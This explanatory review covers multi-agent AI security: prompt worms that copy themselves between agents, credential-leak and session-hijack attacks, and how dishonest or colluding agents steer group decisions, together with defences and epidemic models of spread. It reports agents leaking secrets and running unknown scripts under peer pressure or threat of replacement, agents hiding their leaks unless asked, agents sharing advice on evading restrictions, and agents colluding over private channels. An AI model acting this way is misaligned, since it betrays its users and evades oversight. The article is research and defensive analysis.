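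GPT-5.4 was the exception. It leaked the login in 4 of 36 runs alone and in 25 of 36 as a group, with partial leaks in two more group runs. The gap was wider under ordinary instructions, with no leaks in 12 runs alone and 11 full leaks in 12 runs as a group. However, GPT-5.4 almost never warned the user about phishing, even when it held back the password. In some runs, an agent looked for a login saved under the page's real address, found none and stopped. The lone agent may therefore have resisted more because it matched passwords to addresses carefully than because it recognized fraud. Such matching is harder when one agent browses and another manages the passwords. The credential manager's instructions may also have added to the leaks, since they defined its job as entering stored logins where needed.

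A different attack, Header Heist, gave mixed results. A shopping site reports an error at checkout, and a planted forum post recommends a fix that sends the user's login session to the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell for it in 6% of runs when working alone and 58% when working as a group, and the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 also rose. The rate for GPT-5.2 fell from 75% alone to 47% as a group. This drop does not seem to reflect better judgement, because in 22 of 26 failed attacks on groups built from GPT models, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool, a mistake that would presumably have stopped a legitimate purchase too.

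In this attack, adding security rules made most of the lone agents open the malicious post much less often, while the groups kept opening it at about the same rate.

The last attack, Telephone Loop, works only on groups of agents. Hostile pages get two agents to hand a job back and forth until the software crashes. It succeeded in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50% with GPT-5.4. It never succeeded with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which warned the user in 92% of runs. The crash depends partly on how CrewAI, the framework used in these tests, handles delegation.

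### When the model outweighs the design

Hagag and colleagues repeated the browser tests with five more models. For each model, the table shows the rate of completed harm when it worked alone and the highest rate in any of the 12 group designs.

| Model | Alone | Worst group design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 41% |
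| Llama 70B | 27% | 45% |

The models clearly fall into two sets, although picking the worst of 12 results slightly exaggerates every gap. Models that almost never completed a harmful task alone stayed fairly safe in every design, while those that complied more often alone became much more dangerous in some designs. On code tasks, GPT-5.4 refused at least 98% of requests under every design. Its rate of completing harmful desktop tasks rose from 11.4% to 15.9% under simple delegation, but this was an increase from only five tasks to seven.

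The completion rate also understates how delegation changed GPT-5.4's behavior. When it handed a detailed plan to one executor, it completed only 3% of the harmful browser tasks but took some harmful action in another 25%. Working alone, it took any harmful action in only 3% of tasks. The same kind of simple delegation made GPT-4o safer, so whether a design increases or reduces harm can depend on the model.

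Ying and colleagues found a similar divide. With delegation, the number of tasks DeepSeek-V3.2 completed rose from 15 of 49 to 38, or to 23 when the researchers removed the pressure to finish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from ten to two, and Kimi-K2.5 from twelve to ten. GPT-5 went from 11 to 18, but some of those 18 may have been harmless work. It passed on the harmful intent in only one task and usually rewrote the request to remove it. Ying and colleagues conclude that the rewriting was often incomplete, but they counted a task as completed when the subordinate fully carried out whatever instruction it received.

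In all these experiments, the agents in a group ran on the same model, but companies often give smaller jobs to a cheaper one. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forged records in a file store and asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, about the contents. The forgeries misled the strong model Claude Opus 5 in 1 of 180 runs when it read the files itself, in 75 when it had to rely on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 to read them, and in none when a second copy of Opus 5 read them. The test measures deception, not refusal, but it shows that delegation does no harm when the agent reading the evidence is strong enough to judge it.

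That result seems to conflict with Vault Mirage, where dividing the work among copies of GPT-5.4 removed most of its resistance. The results probably differ because of where the warning signs were. In Wang and Mannby's test, one agent could read both the forged and the genuine records, so a strong model could catch the forgery. In Vault Mirage, the signs were split between the agent that followed the link and the agent that held the password. This may also explain why GPT-5.4 resisted malicious users so well. A harmful request reaches the orchestrator whole, and a model with strong enough training can refuse it there, before the division of work has any effect. Good training offers less protection when the signs of harm are spread over several agents. The developer then has to bring them together, for example by having the credential manager check a page's address before it enters a password.

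## Attacks that spread from agent to agent

The false invoice harmed one firm, and the attack didn't spread beyond that firm's agents. An injected instruction can also tell an agent to pass the same text on to other agents, and if they obey, the attacker only has to reach the first one. Researchers call such text a prompt worm, after the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a user's help. A prompt worm needs no program or software bug because it spreads through the agents' ordinary work of reading, storing and forwarding text.

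### One full cycle

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) divides the cycle into five steps. Suppose the supplier in the earlier example also runs an office assistant.

1. The firm's mail agent reads an email that contains a hidden instruction.
2. The agent writes the instruction, or a summary that keeps its meaning, into the shared notes.
3. The next morning, the software loads the notes into the orchestrator's context, as it does every day. By then someone may have deleted the email.
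4. The orchestrator follows the instruction and has the mail agent include the text in a message to the supplier.
5. The supplier's mail agent reads the message and stores the text, and the cycle starts again.

The third step separates a worm from control-flow hijacking, which has to succeed within a single task. Many personal agents run on a timer, and the software gives them a file of pending tasks to read each time they run. Text in that file therefore reaches the model repeatedly, with no further effort from the attacker. Zha and Wang conclude that reading a file can be more dangerous than writing one, because stored text does nothing until a model reads it.

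Researchers tested three open-source agent frameworks on closed systems. In each framework, one message led to a chain of three infected agents without any human action. A chain that crossed from one framework to another also reached three agents. The researchers withheld the frameworks' names while the developers worked on fixes, and left most of the detailed measurements for a later version of their paper.

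The idea dates from 2024. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents that could process images and chatted in pairs. A single manipulated image in one agent's memory could start the spread, because agents showed each other stored images and kept what they received. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) achieved a similar effect with plain text passed between agents in a group. Another early worm, Morris II, spread among email assistants that looked up old messages before writing new ones. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentWorm* that Morris II never gained lasting control of an assistant and stopped once the assistants' searches no longer returned the poisoned email.

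CORBA, the blocking attack from 2025, spreads similarly. An agent that receives the instruction keeps repeating a useless action and passes the instruction to its neighbours. This repetition uses up the group's computing time as the attack spreads.

### The simplest epidemic model

Epidemiologists have a standard model for a disease that people can catch more than once. Let p be the share of agents that currently carry the instruction. The share changes over time at the rate

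dp/dt = βp(1 − p) − γp

The constant β is the infection rate, the number of agents one carrier would infect per unit of time if no other agent had the instruction yet. The factor 1 − p accounts for messages wasted on agents that already carry the instruction. The constant γ is the cleaning rate, the share of carriers that lose the instruction per unit of time. Carriers can lose it when an operator resets them, for example, and can later be infected again.

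When p is close to zero, the right-hand side is roughly (β − γ)p, so the infection grows if β is above γ and dies out if β is below it. Growth stops at p = 1 − γ/β, when agents are being infected as fast as they are being cleaned.

If the infection rate β is 0.6 per hour and the cleaning rate γ is 0.2 per hour, the infection settles at 1 − 0.2/0.6, or two thirds of the agents. At that level, new infections and cleanings each affect about 13% of all agents per hour. If 1% of the agents carry the instruction at the start, it takes about 10.5 hours to reach a third of all agents and 16 hours to reach 60%. The starting share changes only how long this takes. Doubling γ to 0.4 would halve the final share to one third. Raising γ above 0.6, or using a filter to cut β below 0.2, would end the outbreak.

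The ratio β/γ, here 3, is the reproduction number, the average number of agents that each early carrier infects before someone cleans it. These figures are averages for a large population. In an office assistant with five agents, a lucky early reset could end an infection that the model predicts will grow.

### Where real groups depart from it

The model assumes that every agent is equally likely to reach every other, which a star or chain rules out. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, therefore track each agent separately. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i carries a piece of text, its value in the next round is

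sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The product is over every agent j whose messages agent i can read. Here β is the chance that a carrier passes on the text over one link in one round, and δ has the same role as γ. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one neighbour passes the text to agent i.

The researchers fit the constants by giving one of five agents a random codeword and recording which agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran this test 20 times for each topology.

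| Topology | β | δ | Share carrying the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

Although the mesh's links are the least likely to transmit the infection, it reaches nearly every agent because each one reads four others. An agent has a 37% chance of being infected in a round if one of those four is a carrier, and an 84% chance if all four are.

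The fitted cleaning rate is close to zero throughout, which in the simple model would leave every agent infected. But these fits probably understate how often agents would drop a suspicious instruction, because agents have no reason to reject a meaningless codeword and five rounds are too few to measure slow forgetting.

Xie and colleagues also derive a new threshold, under which early growth requires βρ(A) to exceed δ. Here ρ(A), the spectral radius, measures how strongly the links feed back into one another. With five agents, it is 4 in a mesh, 2 in a star and 0 in a one-way chain. The threshold therefore rules out early growth in a chain, but the codeword still reached 92% of the chain's members because a chain can pass a text to its last agent without any feedback. The threshold detects only spread that can sustain itself, so a developer who relied on it alone would miss this danger.

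The researchers then fitted the model to logs of attacks that planted a false claim. Agents repeated the claim because they took it for useful information. It contained no instruction to copy it, so this is still not a worm. The model fit these logs much less closely, with a typical error of about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 for the codeword in a star. Topology also explained less. LangGraph and CrewAI both ran as stars, but the false claim reached the final result in 99.7% of LangGraph runs and 42% of CrewAI runs. The wording of the claim also changed β. In groups built with LangChain, a bare false claim succeeded in at most 3% of runs, while the same kind of claim presented as company policy or an urgent security fix succeeded in at least 85%.

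The simple model also leaves out where an infection starts. In LangGraph, a false notice reached every agent when it was given to the supervisor, but had an infection rate of only 9.7% when it was given to a worker. In CrewAI, the rates were 100% and 15.9%. Later corrections also have more to undo, because agents build on what they have accepted. In another test, a correction at the second step had one round of contaminated work to undo, and a correction at the sixth step had 3.9 rounds. These figures don't show whether the correction would succeed.

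Agents may also differ in how they catch and pass on an instruction. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an invented example with two classes of agent. Within each class, a carrier infects fewer than one other agent on average, so neither class could sustain an outbreak alone. Infections between the classes raise the overall reproduction number to 1.092, just above the 1 needed for an outbreak to grow. Cutting outside contact and limiting what agents store lower it to 0.381.

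### AgentWorm and its successors

Zhang and colleagues used a worm to attack OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents with more than 40,000 active installations. An OpenClaw agent loads a file of standing instructions each time it starts. The worm gets the agent to add two instructions to that file, one to carry out an action at every start and one to pass the worm on in group chats. The researchers ran their experiments on an isolated network with unmodified OpenClaw software.

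An infected agent could spread the worm by sharing a link to the attacker's web page, recommending a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace, or posting the worm's text directly in a chat. The payload, the harmful part of the worm, either collected information about the computer, wasted its resources, or fetched further orders from the attacker. The researchers ran each combination of route and payload 50 times on each of five models, for 2,250 trials in all. A trial succeeded only if the agent stored the worm, carried out the payload after a restart and then included the worm in a reply to a routine message.

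| Model | Web page | Add-on | Chat text | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The choice of model affected the worm's success more than the route did, and the route mattered more than the payload. Average success ranged from 51% to 82% across routes, but only from 57% to 69% across payloads. Zhang and colleagues' results contradict their claim that success is independent of the payload. When GLM-5 received the worm as chat text, the worm succeeded 62% of the time if its payload collected information and 16% if it fetched orders.

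Giving the infected agent up to three attempts made success more likely. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate rose from 54% after one attempt to 78%. A single-attempt test would therefore underestimate β for agents that meet repeatedly.

Kimi-K2.5 often stored the worm but refused to run the payload. Some of its agents still passed the worm on, and an operator who looked only for harmful actions would have missed them. In a separate test of 90 infected agents, the worm was still in the file after five restarts in every case, so the recovery rate, γ, was zero without outside help.

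The researchers also followed 90 chains through up to five agents. Chains averaged 4.8 infections when the attack spread by add-on, 4.1 by web page and 3.0 by chat text. Add-ons and web pages deliver an identical file each time, but a model rewords chat text as it is passed on, and the instruction gradually becomes vaguer.

Zhang and colleagues put their rates into a version of the simple model with 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others per cycle. If operators cleaned 5% of infected agents per cycle, 95% to 97% of the population would end up infected. If they cleaned half, 37% to 58% still would. These projections assume conditions that favor spread. Every agent runs the same model with default settings, and every contact counts as a full trial of up to three attempts in a quiet channel. The researchers expect slower spread in practice, where other messages compete for an agent's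 attention and a person may notice an odd request.

The weakness also affects Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework. An adapted worm succeeded in 57% of trials there, compared with 91% for the add-on route on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes scans add-ons before installing them and loads their full instructions only when needed, which may explain the lower rate.

*Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), a report in the Russian security magazine Xakep, describes tests of what researchers at Anthropic and EPFL, a Swiss technical university, call mind viruses. The researchers, who published the tests in August 2026, passed four harmful instructions along chains of 20 agents and deleted everything between steps except one file that describes the agent's personality. All four instructions survived to the end, and some changed on the way and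 became more infectious, the opposite of the fading that Zhang and colleagues saw. The file preserved the instruction between steps, and a reworded version that spread better could replace the original.

Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.4 ignored an ideological instruction in a shared coding task, but in the chain it was as vulnerable as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the instruction in its own file, deleted it and warned the agent it was working with.

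### Why removing the first infected agent isn't enough

Suppose the firm discovers that its mail agent has followed a hidden instruction and replaces it with a fresh copy. The instruction is still in the shared notes, which the new agent and the other four all read when they start.

The epidemic model can show this effect with an extra term, α, for the rate at which uninfected agents pick up the instruction from a contaminated store. The equation becomes dp/dt = (βp + α)(1 − p) − γp. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, an infection that spread only between agents would die out. With α = 0.05, it settles at 28% of the agents, and it returns even if the operator cleans all of them at once. The infection no longer has a threshold below which it dies out, so the operator has to clean the store to end it.

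Removing the instruction is harder than deleting one entry, because agents may have summarised it, reworded it or used it in a plan, and a search for the original text will miss some copies. Matsuoka adds that restoring a backup can bring the instruction back, especially if the infected agents had access to the backups.

Other agents can keep an attack going even without shared memory. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) let malicious agents influence a group for one round, then compared two defences. One acted only against the original attackers, and the other also treated the agents they had misled. By the third round, attacks on memory succeeded 11% more under the narrower defence, and attacks through tools 30% more, because the misled agents were spreading the attack themselves.

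### What defences cost

The simplest defence is a warning. In the mind virus tests, one paragraph in the agent's instructions almost stopped the spread. The researchers rewrote their attacks over 15 rounds and tried more than 150 versions on Claude Haiku 4.5, but none infected more than one agent in a chain. Warnings did much less against AgentWorm. The most specific one, which told agents never to change their own files at a stranger's request, lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. When the warning failed, the agent had usually read it in the same file as the worm and followed the worm's more concrete steps. The tests used different models, so a warning that works for one may not work for another.

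Warnings can also make agents worse at working together. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), Peigné and colleagues simulated a group of agents working towards a shared goal after an attacker had taken over one of them. Two of the defences they tested were general safety instructions, and the other two, which they called vaccines, gave agents false memories of having handled malicious requests safely. Both kinds reduced the spread but tended to make the agents less able to cooperate. In terms of the epidemic model, an agent that distrusts the others lowers β for both malicious and useful messages.

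INFA-Guard tries to avoid this by acting only on suspect agents. A separate program tracks how each agent's messages change from round to round and labels the agent as healthy, malicious or misled. INFA-Guard then replaces malicious agents with copies of a healthy one and uses a language model to correct the replies of misled agents. In groups built on GPT-4o-mini, the share of agents behaving wrongly after three rounds fell from 67.5% to 2.1% for attacks through tools and from 38.3% to 6.1% for poisoned memory. For misleading prompts on one set of common-sense questions, it fell only from 59.3% to 23.3%. The defence increased the text the models read by 7.2% and the text they wrote by 9.3%.

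That overhead is low, but INFA-Guard needs labelled examples of attacks for training and at least one round of conversation before it can detect anything. It corrects what misled agents send but not their stored notes, so it doesn't fix contaminated memory.

Xie and colleagues instead check the messages. Their software splits each message into individual claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and returns contradictions to the sender. The table averages results over three frameworks. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word, and developers usually pay by the token.

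| Defence | Results free of the false claim | Usable and free of it | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim checking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim checking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail, a message filter | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

Strict checking used 2.7 times as many tokens as fast checking, for an improvement of five percentage points. AGrail and the control-flow guard kept most results clean, but largely by preventing the group from producing usable ones.

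Zha and Wang found that an agent barred from sending messages could still store the worm, and one barred from writing files could still pass it on. Removing both permissions stopped the worm but also stopped the agent's normal work. They propose tracking contamination instead. After an agent reads untrusted text, the software marks everything the agent writes as suspect, keeps such files away from any model with powerful permissions, and blocks the agent from risky actions. They prove that no worm can complete its cycle under these rules, provided that the software catches every read and every mark persists. They also report that ordinary work continued, but haven't published how long the delays were. Taken literally, the rules would prevent the office assistant's mail agent from telling the orchestrator about any outside email until a separate check had cleared it.

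OpenClaw already has a sandbox, a sealed environment for the agent's tools, that reduced AgentWorm's success to zero. It discards changes to the agent's files when the session ends. Blocking system commands stopped the payloads, but agents still stored and spread the worm at close to the usual rate. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much the sandbox interferes with useful work, though it would presumably discard wanted changes as well. None of the 82 readable configuration files they found on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had the sandbox switched on, though people who publish their settings may not be typical users. Inconvenience is a plausible reason for leaving it off. One user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on a different control, manual approval of commands.

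### Spread outside the laboratory

As of the end of September 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker's self-copying instruction spreading among agents in ordinary use. Matsuoka's review, which covers evidence up to 5 August, found no evidence of a broader scenario in which a dormant instruction reaches many agents and later triggers destruction. It did find real incidents involving parts of this scenario, such as worms in software packages. An outbreak could go unnoticed because few operators inspect what their agents write to memory.

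Researchers have also demonstrated self-spreading attacks on commercial products. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) reports that Håkon Måløy, a security researcher, hid an instruction in a Word document that made Microsoft's Copilot assistant copy the instruction into new documents. Each new infection requires a person to use an infected document as a source, so the speed of spread depends on how often people do this. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March, but two attempted fixes failed. Måløy published his findings after 144 days, with the flaw still open, but withheld the text of the instruction.

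On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its internal system for finding attacks, had produced self-copying prompt injections that agents placed in their own emails and files. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that all of this happened in simulated environments and that OpenAI saw no effects outside them.

The real events closest to such attacks had no outside attacker. OpenAI agents left one another advice on a public wiki about cheating at tasks and evading restrictions, according to *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园's account of a Reuters investigation. Participation in the July attack on Hugging Face also spread through messages between agents. The agents wrote the messages themselves in both cases, so a filter for text from outsiders would not have caught them.

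## How dishonest members steer other agents and group decisions

A worm works only if agents copy text they should have ignored, but a dishonest agent can do harm without planting a hidden instruction, for example by offering help in exchange for something or arguing for a false answer.

### Pressure on a single agent

AE Studio, an American technology company, tested the first of these in autumn 2026. It modelled the test on the July attack on Hugging Face, in which coordinating agents also recruited others. According to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service. They held a secret token, which works like a password, and had explicit instructions not to share it. They could find the solution on a forum with 24 other agents, but to join, each had to post its token and run an unfamiliar installation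 script, which could have contained anything.

In 181 trials, coding agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2% and 0%. The forum agents that made the offer did so openly, and it plainly contradicted an instruction the coding agents already had, so this was not a prompt injection in the usual sense.

The comparison shows that the swarm's forum was more dangerous, but it doesn't show why. If nobody on the ordinary forum asked for a token, the difference between the forums combines the effect of being asked at all with the effect of 24 peers insisting. A forum where a single agent made the same demand would separate these effects.

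Pressure from the task also made agents more likely to run the script. When the researchers told agents that this was their last attempt and that a different agent would replace them if they failed, 34% ran it, compared with 19% without the threat. In another 49 runs, agents learned of the forum only from leftover notes, according to a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026). Even so, 80% opened the forum and 59% signed up, but few took the dangerous steps of posting the token (three agents) or running the script (five).

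The results varied widely between models. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for most of the leaked tokens. TechRadar emphasises that these two are cheaper, while Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, points to their open weights (anyone can download the trained model) and argues that such models are harder to control. The test cannot separate the effects of price, openness and each developer's training. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports that content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so neither has a complete score. The 15% average depends heavily on which models AE Studio included, so a firm choosing one model can't treat it as a forecast for that model.

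Few agents volunteered what they had done. Of the 43 that gave up the token, eight told their users unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked directly. For the script, agents disclosed 15 of 117 runs unprompted and admitted 109 when asked. These counts must include other trials, since 15% of 181 is only about 27. They suggest that asking agents directly after each job would reveal most leaks, though only after the secret was out. De Lucena advises keeping secrets where the agent cannot reach them.

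Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* raises the possibility that training agents to cooperate will make them easier for outside agents to exploit. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says the company now trains some of its models alongside other agents and encourages them to reach goals together. GPT-6.1-Sol's refusals are some evidence that an OpenAI model can still refuse an outside agent, but AE Studio did not compare versions of one model with and without cooperative training.

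### Votes, debates and judges

Many groups combine their members' answers into one decision. In a vote, software counts the members' answers. In a debate, members read each other's answers and reasons, revise their own over several rounds, and then often vote. Other groups leave the decision to a judge, a separate model that reads the members' work. For example, Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and review each other's findings on a shared forum. An arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid.

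Suppose the firm from the earlier examples asks five agents whether the supplier's new account number is genuine. Four honest agents doubt it, and a dishonest one votes yes. In a secret vote, the dishonest agent loses four to one. In a debate, it can claim to have confirmed the number by phone, and if two honest agents believe this, the false answer wins three to two. If a judge model decides, the dishonest agent has to convince only the judge. The judge is a safeguard only if it can check the claim against something other than the agents' arguments, such as the signed contract.

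A dishonest member can also create a false majority without arguing, by voting first. Suppose seven agents vote in turn, each with separate evidence that is right 70% of the time, and each sees the earlier votes. If the first two vote the same way, the third should follow them even when its own evidence disagrees, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Each later agent faces the same choice and follows too, which economists call an information cascade. The result looks unanimous even though no agent after the second has added any evidence.

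The table shows how often the majority is wrong in this example. The dishonest agent always votes for the wrong answer and goes first in the open vote. The honest agents don't suspect it, and they follow their own evidence when the evidence so far is evenly balanced.

| Voting method | Seven honest agents | Six honest, one dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Secret and simultaneous | 13% | 26% |
| Open and in turn | 17% | 43% |

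One dishonest member raises the error rate by 13 percentage points in the secret vote and by 26 in the open vote. Language models don't weigh evidence this neatly, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict how often a real group would fail. They are still a reason to collect each agent's answer before showing that agent the others' answers.

### Misleading a group with true statements

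Checking every claim would expose the invented phone call, but it would not catch manipulation that uses only true statements. Yang and colleagues cite work in which truthful reports steered a group towards a false belief.

Suppose the firm's agents are deciding whether to keep a supplier that has made 20 deliveries, 16 on time and four late. Four dishonest agents each report a different late delivery. Every report is accurate, but the other agents now know of only four deliveries, all late. If they assume these are a fair sample, they will conclude that the supplier is hopeless. Four deliveries chosen at random would have only a 1 in 4,845 chance of being the four late ones, so the sample looks like overwhelming evidence against the supplier.

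The deception lies in which facts were selected for reporting. Digital signatures would miss it, as would Xie and colleagues' claim checking, because nobody altered the reports and they don't contradict each other. Splitting the reports among four agents also makes the selection harder to notice, because each agent reports only one fact.

The other agents could protect themselves by reading the full delivery record, or the developer could specify in advance which facts each member must report. But developers often divide the reading so that no agent has to read everything, and a fixed list may leave out a fact that turns out to matter.

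### How many faulty members a group can tolerate

In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the problem of reaching agreement in a group with dishonest members as the Byzantine generals problem, in which generals around a city must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. A faulty member may stay silent, lie, or tell different members different things. With unsigned messages, agreement is guaranteed only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty. Tolerating f faulty members therefore takes at least 3f + 1 members, so a group of seven can tolerate two.

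A group of three cannot tolerate even one dishonest member. Suppose A tells B to make a payment, but C tells B that A said not to. B can't tell whether C is lying or A gave two different orders, because it receives the same messages in both cases. If C is lying, B should pay, as A asked, so B has to obey whatever A told it directly. But if A is lying, C follows the same rule and does not pay, so the two honest members act differently. Adding a fourth member, D, solves the problem because B, C and D can compare what A told each of them and follow the majority.

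Signatures relax this limit when messages arrive within a known time, since B could then prove that A had signed two different orders. With or without signatures, the honest members will act alike, but the order they follow may be a bad one, such as an order to pay a fraudster.

The guarantee also depends on honest members staying honest. In the classical problem, an honest member that receives false information still follows the procedure. A language model that accepts a lie may begin to spread it, as misled agents did in Zhou and colleagues' tests. A group of seven with one dishonest member starts within the limit, but may exceed it once two others repeat the lie as their own finding.

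Shared training weakens the protection of the Byzantine limit, which is useful only if many members are unlikely to fail at once. Suppose a trick fools each of seven agents 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, it fools three or more of them, too many for the Byzantine guarantee, in 2.6% of cases. If they are copies of one model that react identically, it fools all seven in 10% of cases, so the group is no safer than a single agent.

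Even a partial overlap in errors causes much of this damage. A simple majority vote fails when at least four of the seven agents are wrong, which happens in 0.27% of cases if their errors are independent. If a fifth of each agent's errors come from a flaw all seven share, and the rest are independent, the vote fails in about 2.1% of cases, roughly eight times as often. The shared flaw alone makes the vote fail in 2% of cases, so adding more copies of the same model cannot bring the rate below that.

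Using different models helps only if they don't all rely on the same source. Seven models from seven developers may agree on a false account number if they all read it in the same forged email. Varying what agents read has some practical support. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, gave one reviewing agent a worker's full transcript, another only its output, and a third only the code base. None caught everything, but Cursor says they were more reliable together. This is the company's own finding about ordinary mistakes, and a liar could try to plant the same falsehood in all three places.

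Any limit stated as a fraction also depends on who counts as a member. Networks of the 1980s usually had a fixed list of machines, while an agent may be able to start copies of itself during a task. If an attacker adds three dishonest agents to seven honest ones, the group has ten members and can still tolerate them. A fourth breaks the guarantee, because a group of eleven can also tolerate only three. In a simple majority vote, eight newcomers outvote the original seven. Security researchers call adding members in this way a Sybil attack, and a similar trick can make a human audience believe in a false consensus. Yang and colleagues conclude that a claim about the tolerable share of dishonest agents is incomplete without a description of how the system admits members, checks their identity and treats the copies they create.

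### How Colosseum audits collusion

Dishonest members can also emerge from within a group, when some of its agents begin to coordinate towards their own goal. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring this in groups whose members should all be working towards one shared score. In one task, the agents play schoolchildren dividing up jobs such as copying a poster. In two others, they assign software tickets or transfer hospital patients. The agents take turns posting messages for several rounds, and then each chooses its actions.

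The tasks take the form of a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each agent controls certain choices, and every combination of choices x has a team score F(x), which is a sum of smaller scores. Now take a coalition of at least two agents, and hold everyone else's choices fixed. The coalition is collusive by a margin Δ if

F(x*) − F(coalition's choices, others' choices) ≥ Δ

Ideally, x* would be the best possible combination. Agents may not find it, so in practice the baseline is what the same group achieves under the same procedure without collusion. The shortfall from this baseline is called regret. Because F is a sum, the researchers can also calculate what would have happened if the coalition had chosen differently, without rerunning the conversation.

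Suppose a team of agents divides up software tickets. Two of them could each take a hard ticket, worth 8 points to the team, or an easy one, worth 5. Normally both take hard tickets and the team scores 40. If they privately agree to take easy ones, the score drops to 34. This drop, the regret, is 6 points, so the agreement counts as collusion if the threshold Δ is 5 but not if it is 10.

An agent may also care about both goals. Nakamura and colleagues describe such an agent as maximising (1 − λ)F + λC, where C is the coalition's secret score and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on it. If an easy ticket earns the coalition 6 points and a hard one earns it nothing, the agent switches to the easy ticket only when λ exceeds one third. Below that, it has a secret interest but still behaves like a loyal member. The researchers set an intended λ through the agents' instructions, then estimate the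 actual value from what the agents do and write, since the models don't calculate it.

The researchers measure collusion in two ways. They assess the agents' actions with a regret-based score called coalition advantage, and they use a language model as a judge of the agents' conversations. The two measures can disagree. Agents may plan to collude and then choose ordinary actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". They suggest that poor coordination, a lack of workable options or a safeguard may prevent the agents from carrying out the plan. As the ticket example suggests, a secret interest may also be too weak to change the agents' choice. Agents may also act against the team while their messages look innocent. An auditor who used only the judge would wrongly report harm in the first case and miss it in the second.

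The main experiment gives two agents a private channel alongside the public one, but no secret goal and no instruction to collude. The researchers use the private channel to test whether agents will exploit a chance to talk unobserved, and don't claim that real systems have one. Across 19 models, they report what they call unprompted collusion in both actions and conversations, and they found the tendency in most of the models.

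One of the researchers' own examples is weak evidence of an intention to work against the group. In a private message from this experiment, an agent claims the poster job because the job is urgent and suits its skills, then suggests that the two agents avoid duplicating work. This reads like good teamwork, and the researchers estimate λ for it at about zero, although their definition of unprompted collusion requires a value above zero. In the contrasting example, from agents instructed to pursue a secret goal, one agent proposes to prank the teacher while the other covers for it, so that both escape the heavy poster work. Messages like the first could still put the rest of the group at a disadvantage, because two agents that can plan privately may get the best jobs.

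Nakamura and colleagues also varied the coalition's goal, its members' persuasiveness and the topology. Changing any of these could encourage or discourage collusion, often with a trade-off against the team's score. The researchers designed the tasks to make the models less likely to recognise that they were being tested, but did not measure whether they did.

### Separating collusion from a shared mistake

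Two agents can make the same harmful choice without colluding. If two shops use copies of one model to set prices and both arrive at the same high price, the copies may have coordinated, or each may have independently given the same answer to the same question. The customer pays the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Monitoring the agents' messages may stop collusion, while the shops need different models or different data to fix a shared error.

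A good first test is to cut every connection between the agents, including their view of each other's prices. If the prices still match, communication did not cause the match. Replacing one agent's model with another developer's, or giving the two agents different market data, can then show whether the shared model or the shared data was responsible.

If the match disappears, the cause may still be honest coordination, so Colosseum keeps the public channel and changes only whether two members can also talk in private. A drop in the team's score then suggests the private channel did harm, but the extra messages could simply have confused the agents. Giving the pair a second channel that everyone can read would test for this, since it adds as much conversation without the secrecy. These comparisons need to include the agents' actions, because agents can hide signals in messages that look ordinary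 to a monitor.

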